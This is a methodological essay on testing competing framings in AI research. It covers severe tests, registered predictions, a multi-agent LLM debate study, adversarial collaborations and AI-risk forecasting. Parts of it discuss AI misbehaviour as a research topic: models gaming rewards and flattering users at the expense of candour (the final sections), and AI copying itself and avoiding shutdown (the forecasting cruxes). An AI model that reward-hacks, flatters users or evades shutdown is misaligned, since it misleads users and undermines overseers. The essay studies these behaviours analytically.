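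Wang and Huang's prediction that more tools will worsen unevaluated work specifies only the direction of a change. If a large experiment is bound to find some change, and either direction is equally likely without their theory, a correct prediction gives a Bayes factor of at most 2. Predicting the exact amount of flattery from a model's loss of candour would be riskier. If a wrong theory had a one in 20 chance of coming close enough to the measured amount, success could give a Bayes factor of up to 20.

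Mayo calls a test severe if a false claim would very probably fail it. In *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*, she quotes Ceci and three co-authors, who describe severe tests of a claim as "designed to find its flaws". Registering a prediction in advance doesn't make a test severe. Fukui registered some of the iatrogenesis studies, for example, but they use an index that rises when a safety instruction works, which makes the test hard to fail.

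### What to write down

A usable disconfirmation test has six parts. The table shows each part for diffusion of responsibility, using the sepsis task and a single agent that may be told about colleagues.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measured quantity | How often the agent runs the whole program on patient data before submitting it |
| Prediction and threshold | A fall of 20 points when the agent hears that eight others are also checking; 10 or more counts as success |
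| The rival's prediction | No fall, if division of labour is the cause |
| Auxiliary assumptions | The agent believes what it hears, and tests about 80 percent of the time when it thinks nobody else will |
| Losing result | A fall of less than 10 points when both assumptions hold |
| Judge | Someone outside the team, who reads the logs without knowing what each agent heard |

With 200 runs of each kind, a true fall of 20 points would miss the threshold about 1 percent of the time, and chance alone would produce a fall that reaches it less than 1 percent of the time. The test is therefore severe if division of labour is the only alternative, but not against sensible effort-saving, which predicts the same fall.

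Researchers need to write down the auxiliary assumptions because a prediction never follows from a framing alone. Suppose a prediction comes true 95 percent of the time if the framing and the assumptions are both right, and 10 percent of the time otherwise. If a researcher gives the framing a 30 percent chance of being right and is 80 percent sure of the assumptions, a failed prediction lowers the framing's probability to about 9 percent. If she is only 50 percent sure of the assumptions, it falls to about 18 percent. Checking the assumptions beforehand therefore makes a failed prediction stronger evidence against the framing.

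Writing the conclusion for each possible outcome in advance also helps. Yuan (2026) did this in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, before the main experiment on whether training a small model to prefer some answers over others damages its skills. If accuracy on all three tasks reliably stayed within five points of where it started, Yuan would conclude that the damage was small everywhere. Otherwise, Yuan would conclude that the damage depended on the task. Accuracy fell by 0.6, 3.5 and 30 points, so the second conclusion applied.

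A language model used to grade answers also needs an accuracy standard set in advance. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) set one for the model that marked other models' answers. The grader fell short, so the study's main results rely on a simpler rule that looks for the correct words.

### A transition that did not appear

*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026) used mathematics from statistical physics to predict when a group of language models will agree on a wrong answer. In the main experiment, 32 agents, all copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, debate whether a claim about the climate is true. In each of eight rounds, the agents post short messages, read those of a few others and give a snap judgement. The experimenter sets how many agents start with the correct answer and roughly how many sources each one reads.

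Fukushima treats each agent as a simplified neuron that responds partly at random. If an agent reads c messages on the correct side and w on the wrong side, then

- log-odds of a correct answer = h + ac − bw

Here a and b are the weights of a single message, and both shrink as the agent reads more messages. h is how strongly the claim's wording pushes the agent towards the correct answer before it reads any messages. Fukushima estimated all three from 31,824 queries to single agents, before running any groups.

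The equation describes how the share of correct agents changes from round to round and where it settles. It implied that if agents read fewer than 6.4 of their 31 possible sources on average, no group could settle on the wrong answer, however few of its members started out right. Fukushima registered this transition at 0.435, with a margin of 0.03, on a scale where higher numbers mean less reading. The test used groups in which at most a quarter of the agents started out right, and the share of these groups that ended up wrong had to fall below 20 percent near the predicted point.

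Fukushima ran 1,414 episodes. In the main set, as the number of sources agents read fell from about ten to just under four, the share of groups that ended up wrong fell from 98 to 75 percent. The share moved in the predicted direction but never came close to 20 percent. Even when 24 of the 32 agents began with the correct answer, the group ended up correct in only 28 to 45 percent of episodes.

Fukushima traced the failure to h. The registered calculation took h from 17 calibration claims, where it averaged 0.94, but h was only 0.16 to 0.55 for the four claims that the groups debated. The study estimates that an agent that reads four messages on each side answers correctly 53 percent of the time when h is 0.94, but only 35 to 44 percent of the time when h is in the lower range. An evenly divided group would therefore tend to drift toward the wrong answer instead of the correct one. Fukushima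 repeated the calculation with each claim's own h and the original message weights. In this version, 93 to 100 percent of episodes that started with few correct agents would end with the wrong answer, compared with the 75 to 99 percent observed.

The test also had a design fault. The transition at 0.435 describes where a group settles if it debates forever, but these groups had only eight rounds. In a simulation of the registered theory over eight rounds, wrong endings fell below 20 percent only at 0.63, when agents read about five sources. Groups that followed the theory would therefore have failed the registered test. Fukushima could have discovered this by running the simulation first. But the fault doesn't explain the result when agents read just under four sources, where 75 percent of episodes ended wrong in the experiment, compared with 0.1 percent in the simulation.

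### Repair or excuse

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists may reasonably keep a theory after a failed prediction and change one of its auxiliary assumptions, provided that the change leads to new predictions that succeed. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. When Mercury also strayed, some astronomers made the same kind of change and proposed a planet they called Vulcan. Only telescope observations could show which proposal was right, and nobody ever found Vulcan.

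Meehl built on this idea. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), which summarises a paper he published in 1990, explains that a theory is worth saving if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. Meehl called this having "money in the bank". Any change made to save the theory should also leave its core alone, follow from that core and lead to something new.

The equation in Fukushima's theory described single agents well, but the theory had never correctly predicted what a group would do. The assumption that failed concerned the value of h, which is an input to the calculation and not part of the theory's core. However, Fukushima had reason to doubt that assumption before the test. The values of h had already shifted once, when the agents' instructions changed from a bare question to the full experimental prompt. Fukushima had also chosen the four debated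 claims because h seemed close to zero for them, yet the registered prediction used the higher values from the calibration claims.

The repair led Fukushima to a new proposal, that Llama leans towards affirming whatever a claim asserts. He registered a test of it against two rivals, that the model favours false content and that it follows what it already believes. If the proposal was right, rewriting the four false claims to deny what they had asserted should reverse the outcome, while both rivals implied that it should not. On average, 0 to 43 percent of agents ended up correct on the original claims, compared with 98 to 100 percent on the rewritten ones. The proposal passed this fairly severe test for Llama, but a second model, Qwen3 8B, didn't show the same tendency.

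Fukushima questioned single Qwen agents about 20 new claims, chose eight, and calculated what groups would do with each claim at two levels of reading. A group might always end up correct, always end up wrong, or end up either way depending on how many agents started out correct. The calculation matched the experiment in 15 of 16 cases. But the outcome depended on the starting point in 11 of the 16, so predicting this every time would have been right 11 times, and the 16 cases involve only eight claims. The tipping points are better evidence. In those 11 cases, the calculated share of initially correct agents at which the outcome flips was off by only four percentage points on average.

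Fukushima registered the rule for choosing the eight claims but not the predictions about them. The published predictions use an estimation method that Fukushima settled on later, though the method uses only single-agent data and changed only one of the 16 classifications. The registrations were files in the project's own repository, each with a date and a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone edited the file. A fingerprint is convincing only if an outsider recorded it at the time, as a public registry does. The lack of an outside record hardly matters for the first prediction, which failed, because nobody would forge a prediction that failed. It matters more for the rewording test, which succeeded.

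The revision was legitimate, but the revised theory claims less. Measurements of single agents do seem to predict how groups behave at a given level of reading. But no experiment has yet confirmed the original prediction that wrong agreement becomes impossible once agents read little enough, as Fukushima acknowledges. The theory also now requires measuring h for each claim. A good next step would be to publicly register predicted tipping points for a third model and compare them with those from a calculation that uses h but ignores how much agents read. If both predicted equally well, the physics would add little.

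### How often registered predictions hold

Failures like Fukushima's are common when researchers can't hide them. In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers. They found that 96 percent of the ordinary papers reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of the registered reports.

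Unselective testing seems unlikely to produce the higher figure. Suppose half of all hypotheses are true, and studies support true ones 80 percent of the time and false ones 5 percent of the time. Then 42.5 percent of results will be positive. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80 percent would be. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduce selective publication and false positives. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, which would widen the gap.

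Some AI researchers have begun to report how often their own predictions hold. For *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) registered 18 predictions, mostly about whether better prompts help a language model with the group it handles worst, such as the language in which it is worst at spotting toxic comments. Five held, nine failed and four held in part, although the researchers already had long experience with these measurements.

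One of the misses was narrow. Marchenko and Somov had predicted that no prompt would raise the lowest score among six languages by more than 3.1 points, their advance estimate of the most that luck could produce. The best prompt raised it by 3.4. When they recalculated the limit from the final data, it came to 4.4. The prediction would have held under that limit, but they still counted it as a miss.

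Other studies had mixed results. Yuan reports three falsified hypotheses. Tran predicted that asking a model again without supplying the answer would repair fewer than 15 percent of its persistent errors, and this held in two registered replications. These studies are too few to give a success rate for AI research, and people who publish their own failures may be unusually careful. Still, a reader could reasonably expect a new framing's first registered prediction to fail.

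### The Olympiad forecasts

A prediction that comes true may do little to settle a dispute. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky, looked for forecasts they disagreed on and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as 16.

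In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six Olympiad problems. Luong and Lockhart report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) that it scored 35 out of 42, which the Olympiad's coordinators certified. OpenAI also announced a gold-medal result, but Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that the company evaluated its own model and had not entered the contest.

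The two possible outcomes would have provided different amounts of evidence:

- gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, or one bit in Yudkowsky's favour
- no gold: 0.92 / 0.84 = 1.10, or about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favour

Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally would now give Yudkowsky's view a 67 percent probability. Even that is probably too high, because both men had thought about the question only briefly and neither forecast followed from a general theory. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* suggested multiplying the odds by about 1.05 instead of 2, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

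Christiano had also written in advance that the result would have little bearing on deep facts about intelligence or on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. But he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a very abrupt takeoff in AI abilities from 30 to 50 percent. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal was a poor measure even of mathematical ability. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved.

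The two men had not fully agreed on the terms either. Yudkowsky had mentioned the end of 2025 as the deadline, while Christiano wanted to require an AI built before that year's contest, as he explained on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The ambiguity could have mattered if the first gold had come in December, but it did no harm because the market eventually resolved in favor of a gold medal and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

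Pushing the Bayes factor past 20 would take five independent results like this one, all favouring the same side. A single result could reach 20 if one side had given it a probability of 80 percent and the other 4 percent. Opponents should therefore look for questions on which they disagree sharply, as two camps of consciousness researchers did in the COGITATE project. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for such questions and couldn't find a good one, which suggests that their general views implied little about the next few years.

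### Ideas too young to test

A researcher could object that these standards would reject good ideas too early. New frameworks are often vague because nobody has worked out how to measure what they describe, and their first tests rest on uncertain assumptions. If a prediction depends on five independent assumptions, each 80 percent likely to be right, all five will be right only about a third of the time, so even a correct framework would usually fail its test. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should seem to shift as the Earth moves, but astronomers who looked for the shift couldn't find it. His supporters said the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible, which sounded like an excuse until Friedrich Bessel measured it in 1838.

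This is a good argument against abandoning a framework after one failure. Meehl (1990) asked when the evidence for a psychological theory is good enough to justify amending it, and when it is so messy that psychologists should drop the theory and work on something else. That is a decision about how to spend time, and a single test rarely settles it. But the argument doesn't justify avoiding tests. Copernicus's supporters could name an observation that better telescopes should eventually make possible. If the supporters of an AI framing can't name a comparable observation, the framing may still suggest experiments, but a regulator shouldn't rely on it.

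Researchers can also explore one part of their data freely, fix their hypotheses, and then look at the rest only once. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this in *Strangers to Themselves*, a study of whether language models can predict their own behaviour. This method suits a young framework, but it is a weaker test than a prediction about new material, because both parts of the data come from the same collection. Fukushima's calculation might well have passed such a test, since claims held back at random from the calibration set would have had similar values of h on average.

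Tests on AI models are also often cheap, so researchers needn't drop a framework after one failed test. The model queries in Marchenko and Somov's study cost $89.82 in total. A researcher who thinks a bad assumption caused the failure can replace the assumption, register a new prediction and often test it within weeks. If several repairs in a row each explain only the failure that prompted them, she should probably work on something else.

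## Research done jointly by opponents

A researcher who registers a prediction still decides how risky it is. She can predict something that her rival's theory also implies, or rely on an assumption that she can blame if the prediction fails. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposing views design and publish a study together, so someone who hopes the prediction will fail can check it before anyone collects data.

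*Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) traces the method to a 1988 paper on goals at work. The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had obtained very different results on whether people do better when they help set their own goals. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they designed new experiments together and found that much of the difference came from how they had presented goals to the people who had no say in them. Latham had explained why the goal was reasonable, whereas Erez had only told people what it was.

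More often, one side publishes a critique, the other replies, and the first adds a rejoinder. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who championed adversarial collaboration, thought these exchanges were a poor use of time because hardly anyone admits an error or learns from the other side. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, quote his view that joint studies would bring research closer to "the ideal of science as a cumulative social product".

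Opponents who collaborate usually begin by working out what they disagree about, because they may use the same word for different things. Each side then names a result that its theory implies and the rival theory doesn't, and says what result would make it less confident in its theory. They agree on measurements, often with help from a neutral arbiter, and register the plan and how they will interpret each outcome. Ideally, people with no stake in either theory collect and analyse the data. Both sides sign the paper, and if they still disagree about the results, each can write its own discussion.

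Much of the benefit of working with an opponent comes before the experiment is run. A supporter of diffusion of responsibility who worked alone might compare one AI agent with a team of nine, although division of labour would also make the team do worse. An opponent would point this out at the start and ask for something like the experiment with imaginary colleagues.

### Two theories of consciousness

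The largest adversarial collaboration, COGITATE, tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Stanislas Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself, and its supporters expect the relevant network to be mainly towards the back of the brain.

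In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) measured the brain activity of 256 people. They used fMRI, which tracks blood flow, for 120 people and MEG, which detects magnetic fields, for 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. They had to spot targets, such as a particular face, but many of the pictures were irrelevant to the task. All the pictures were easy to see, so neither side could blame a failed prediction on a faint image.

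Proponents of both theories endorsed three pairs of predictions, and the rules for passing and failing, in advance:

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | The front holds both the category and the orientation. Result: category yes, orientation mostly no | The back holds both, and the front adds nothing. Result: yes |
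| How does the brain maintain it? | The front responds when the picture appears and again when it vanishes. Result: only when it appears | The back stays active as long as the picture lasts. Result: yes for category, no for orientation |
| Which areas work together? | The front briefly synchronises with areas that recognise faces and objects. Result: no on the registered measure, yes on a later one | Areas at the back stay synchronised while the picture lasts. Result: only briefly |

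The workspace theory failed most seriously in predicting what happens when a picture vanishes. The person then sees a blank screen instead of a face, so the workspace should broadcast the change, but none of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pair of responses. Poor sensitivity is an unlikely explanation, because many of these electrodes responded when the picture appeared, and the same analysis found the predicted pair in visual areas. The front also held little information about which way a face was turned, although participants could plainly see it.

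Integrated information theory's most serious failure was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. The theory passed its test on duration, but only 25 of 657 electrodes in that region stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. Ferrante and colleagues call their rules lenient, because success on any one feature, such as category, was often enough to avoid a failure.

Each side then wrote its own interpretation. Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch wrote that the results supported their overall claim that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. They thought the missing synchrony might well be due to sparse data, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front. They also suggested that they might have predicted the wrong frequency, and complained that the analysis had used looser rules for choosing electrodes than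 the registered plan. Dehaene emphasised the response when a picture appeared, which he said his theory had predicted and its rival had not. He also cited the synchrony found with the later measure.

The point about electrodes is reasonable, and researchers can test it. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice. The suggestion about frequency is only a repair until it leads to a new prediction that succeeds. A supporter of the workspace theory could offer a similar repair by saying that participants paid no attention to the moment the picture vanished. Asking participants to report that moment would test this.

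Both theories have a mathematical or computational core, which Ferrante and colleagues say is difficult to test directly, and a separate proposal about which parts of the brain implement it. The experiment tested only the proposals about the brain, so after a failed prediction either side could keep its core and say that a different part of the brain implements it. Explanations of AI failures borrowed from other fields often have the same structure. Someone who uses natural selection to explain why AI models flatter users could respond to a failed prediction by saying that selection acts at a different stage of training.

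### What the critics objected to

The consortium tried to keep proponents away from the data, but the separation was incomplete. Boly, one of the proponents, led a site that collected electrode data, according to the project's website, ARC-COGITATE. This may have made little difference, because researchers at other institutions led the analysis of those recordings.

The New York Times (2025) describes a harsher criticism from Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory of consciousness, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He thought the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. The consortium finalized its list of regions only in June 2022, after seeing some early results. It then tested the predictions on two-thirds of the fMRI and MEG data, which it had held back for this purpose, but it held back none of the electrode data, which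 provided some of the most important results.

Lau also helped write an open letter, which 124 experts signed, calling integrated information theory pseudoscience and arguing that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". The project was meant to replace hostile exchanges but caused this one, though mainly with people who had not taken part.

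The psychologist Joel Snyder objected that other theories could have produced the same predictions. In *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) develop this point, arguing that such a test counts against a kind of prediction rather than a particular theory. For example, some theories in which the brain monitors its own states also predict that the front of the brain holds information about what a person sees.

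This limits the test, but the test is still useful. Suppose there are four theories, each with a 25 percent chance of being true. Two of them give a signal an 80 percent chance of appearing, and the other two give it a 20 percent chance. If the signal doesn't appear, the first two theories fall to 10 percent each and the others rise to 40 percent each. The experiment shifts belief from one pair to the other, but it can't distinguish the theories within a pair. Opponents who test two AI framings should therefore ask which other framings make the same predictions, including ordinary ones such as unclear instructions.

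Lau saw no sign that the results had affected the theories. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who admired the study, told The New York Times that the best anyone can hope for is that other people may change their minds. That would make such studies worthwhile, since undecided researchers also need to know what to believe.

### The people who have tried it

Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people from 18 adversarial collaborations and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 projects. Most found the work harder than their usual research, mainly because the two sides argued at length about methods, but serious personal conflict was rare. Most thought the result was better than their other work, and none thought it was worse.

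About 34 percent said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Many in the last group had learned when each side's idea applied, which refined their theories without disproving either. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat.

This may be reasonable if the evidence was mixed. One arbiter who had overseen several projects said the results tended to show that both sides had exaggerated beforehand. But no participant said the results had supported the other side more than their own, and five complained their opponents had not changed their views enough. If the results had favoured each side equally often and everyone had judged them fairly, some participants should have said the results favoured their opponents.

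The sample is also likely to make the method look better than it is. All 29 people came from projects that had led to a publication or were close to one, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Twenty-seven of them said they would take part in another collaboration, though nine of those had reservations. If another 29 people had been in projects that collapsed, and none of them would try again, the true share willing to do so would be 47 percent instead of 93. Opponents could make such failures visible by announcing a collaboration when it starts and reporting publicly if they give up.

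Participants recommended choosing an opponent who is willing to learn, appointing an arbiter both sides trust, and writing down the terms before starting. They also suggested including junior researchers, who are often less attached to either theory. Isch and colleagues add that if a theory's main supporters refuse to take part, less prominent supporters could represent it. This would suit disputes about AI framings, where the person who proposed a framing may have the most to lose.

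COGITATE took seven years from the first meeting to publication, partly because of the pandemic. Opponents who study AI can work much faster, and they need to, because the model they are arguing about may soon be out of date.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI risk

Isch and colleagues relied on people's reports of their own beliefs. A study of AI risk improved on this by recording forecasts before and after. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were not. It defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters,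 people with an excellent record of forecasting shorter-term questions. The study was later published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025).

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their forecasts barely converged:

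| Group | Median risk at the start | Median risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the drop in the concerned group's forecasts may have had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Of the six members who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. At the end, moving someone from the sceptics' median forecast to the concerned group's would still have taken evidence with a Bayes factor of about 208.

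An earlier and larger tournament had a similar result. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of discussion had little effect on either side, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

The participants in the smaller study also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's mind. They wanted questions that would resolve by 2030 and change forecasts for 2100 as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5 percent.

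An example shows how an important question can have so little effect. Suppose a concerned participant thinks there is an 80 percent chance that evaluators will find these abilities. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 22 percent if they do and 12 percent if they don't, for an overall risk of 20 percent. A sceptic thinks there is a 30 percent chance that evaluators will find them, and puts the risk at 0.3 percent if they do and 0.04 percent if they don't, for an overall risk of about 0.12 percent. If evaluators find the abilities, both become more worried, and the gap between them grows from about 20 points to almost 22.

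The example also shows a weakness in measuring disagreement by percentage points. The sceptic's estimate more than doubles, and the ratio between the two people's odds falls by more than half, but the gap in points grows. Questions that matter to sceptics would score higher on a measure based on odds.

It is too early to score the two groups because most of the questions don't resolve until 2030. METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack is relevant to the question about dangerous abilities but doesn't settle it, since breaking into another company's systems is not the same as copying oneself and avoiding shutdown.

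The Forecasting Research Institute considered several possible reasons for the disagreement. Misunderstanding was probably not the main one, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement, but expectations about the more distant future explained more. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at most economically valuable thinking by 2100, but the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40 and 30 percent, to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years.

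The fourth reason was a difference in outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Each side compared AI with a different set of past events, as people do when they argue about evolution and AI training. No event before 2030 is likely to show which comparison is better.

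Participants also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. That is sensible if the peers have seen new evidence, but if everyone waits for everyone else to change first, a group may keep a belief that each member would have dropped alone.

### Agreement without a test

Another pair of opposing teams wrote down what they agreed on. The scenario *AI 2027* describes progress that speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In November 2025, the two teams published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had brought them together and written a first draft.

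The article lists 11 points of agreement. Both sides think that AI systems will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks, that nobody has solved alignment, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agree that if AI matched the best people at virtually everything within a decade, it would not be a normal technology. They disagree about whether such AI is likely to arrive that soon, and about how well benchmark scores indicate usefulness in real work.

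Some of the authors had spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Christiano and Yudkowsky had similarly struggled to find something to bet on. An event that both views predict isn't evidence for one over the other. The authors said they were working on measurements that would distinguish the two futures, but the article doesn't include a test.

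The agreement is still useful to a policymaker. Both sides want independent audits and stronger whistleblower protection, so a government can adopt these without deciding who is right about the 2030s. Someone who wants to know which view is true needs a question on which the two sides disagree. One possibility is the value of *RE-Bench*, a set of AI research tasks. *AI 2027* treats scores on it as some evidence of how close AI is to automating research, while the other side doubts that such scores reveal much about real jobs. Each side could predict how much faster a laboratory would finish its projects after adopting a model with a certain score.

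Supporters of rival framings should find this easier, because they are explaining failures that already occur. If two of them can't name any experiment on a current model for which they expect different results, their framings may differ only in wording.

### A procedure for theoretical disputes

Some disputes are harder to test, either because nobody knows how to measure the important quantity or because, as in the "hot mess" debate, they concern systems that don't exist yet. McQueen and Müller designed a five-step procedure for such cases, in which an advocate defends a theory and a critic challenges it:

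1. They agree on the theory's weak points and on what would count as an answer to the critic's concerns.
2. The critic writes the strongest version of the theory in her own words and practises defending it, while the advocate corrects misunderstandings.
3. The critic develops objections, and the advocate checks that they apply to the theory as the two have stated it.
4. The advocate replies, using only ideas that published versions of the theory already contain. They repeat the third and fourth steps as often as necessary.
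5. At least one of them concedes something. The critic may concede that the theory can meet an objection without revision, but only through a new argument that wasn't obvious. The advocate may concede that the theory needs new ideas or changes.

The opponents publish only if they reach the fifth step. If the advocate can easily answer every objection, the two sides have not learned enough to justify a paper.

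McQueen and Müller developed the procedure while criticising each other's work on consciousness and the foundations of physics. In one project, McQueen defended a proposal that consciousness causes quantum states to collapse, with Ian Durham as a neutral mediator. They built the simplest possible test case and found that the proposal needed surprisingly many extra terms. They swapped roles in the other project. Taking turns gives each person a reason to be fair, because a critic who misrepresents the other person's theory will soon depend on that person to represent her own theory fairly.

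So far, the evidence for the procedure consists mainly of these two projects by the people who invented it. The procedure also can't replace a severe test, because it can't show that a theory is false. The worst outcome for the advocate is having to revise the theory. The rule about publishing could also create a bias. If ten pairs try the procedure and the theory easily survives in seven, readers will see only the other three cases and may think that theories of this kind are weaker than they are.

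### How it might work for one framing

Wang and Huang's economic theory of reward hacking would suit this procedure, because nobody can yet measure a model's effort directly. Suppose an economist defends the theory and an engineer who trains models doubts it. They agree that its weakest point is the assumption of a fixed budget of effort. The economist must then show either that training has something like a fixed budget or that the theory works without one.

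The engineer then writes the strongest version she can. She leaves out the claim that a measured quality gets too much effort whenever its index exceeds 1, because the earlier accuracy example contradicts it. She mainly objects that training may improve several qualities at once. The economist replies that a single answer has limited room, and the engineer points out that models can write longer answers.

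The economist now tries a different argument. Instead of a fixed budget, suppose that each unit of effort has the same cost, c, and the model can use as much as is worth paying for. If v is a quality's effective weight and quality still grows with the square root of effort, the best amount of effort is

- effort = (v / 2c)²

This depends only on the quality's own weight. The table uses the earlier example of accuracy, pleasantness and candour to show how much effort each quality gets under the two assumptions, as a multiple of what the developer would want.

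| Quality | Effective weight | With a fixed budget | Without a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.1 | 0.66 | 1.21 |
| Pleasantness | 2 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| Candour | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The engineer would have to concede that her objection doesn't refute the theory's explanation of flattery and lost candour, because pleasantness gets too much effort and candour too little in both columns. She would also have to put back the claim she left out, which is true when there is no fixed budget.

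The economist would have to concede that the theory doesn't yet explain why flattery should make a model less accurate. Effort on accuracy falls by a third under one assumption and rises by a fifth under the other, so the theory needs an account of what, if anything, is scarce in training. He would also have to stop citing Holmström and Milgrom's employee as evidence on this point.

These concessions suggest an experiment that doesn't require measuring effort. The two could double the reward for pleasantness, from 3 to 6, and see whether accuracy falls. If the model has a fixed budget of effort, accuracy's share would drop from 22 percent to 9 and answers should become less accurate, but if it has no fixed budget, accuracy should stay the same. They would have to use questions on which the user has expressed no opinion, because a model that flatters a mistaken user becomes less accurate by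 agreeing, whether or not its effort is limited.
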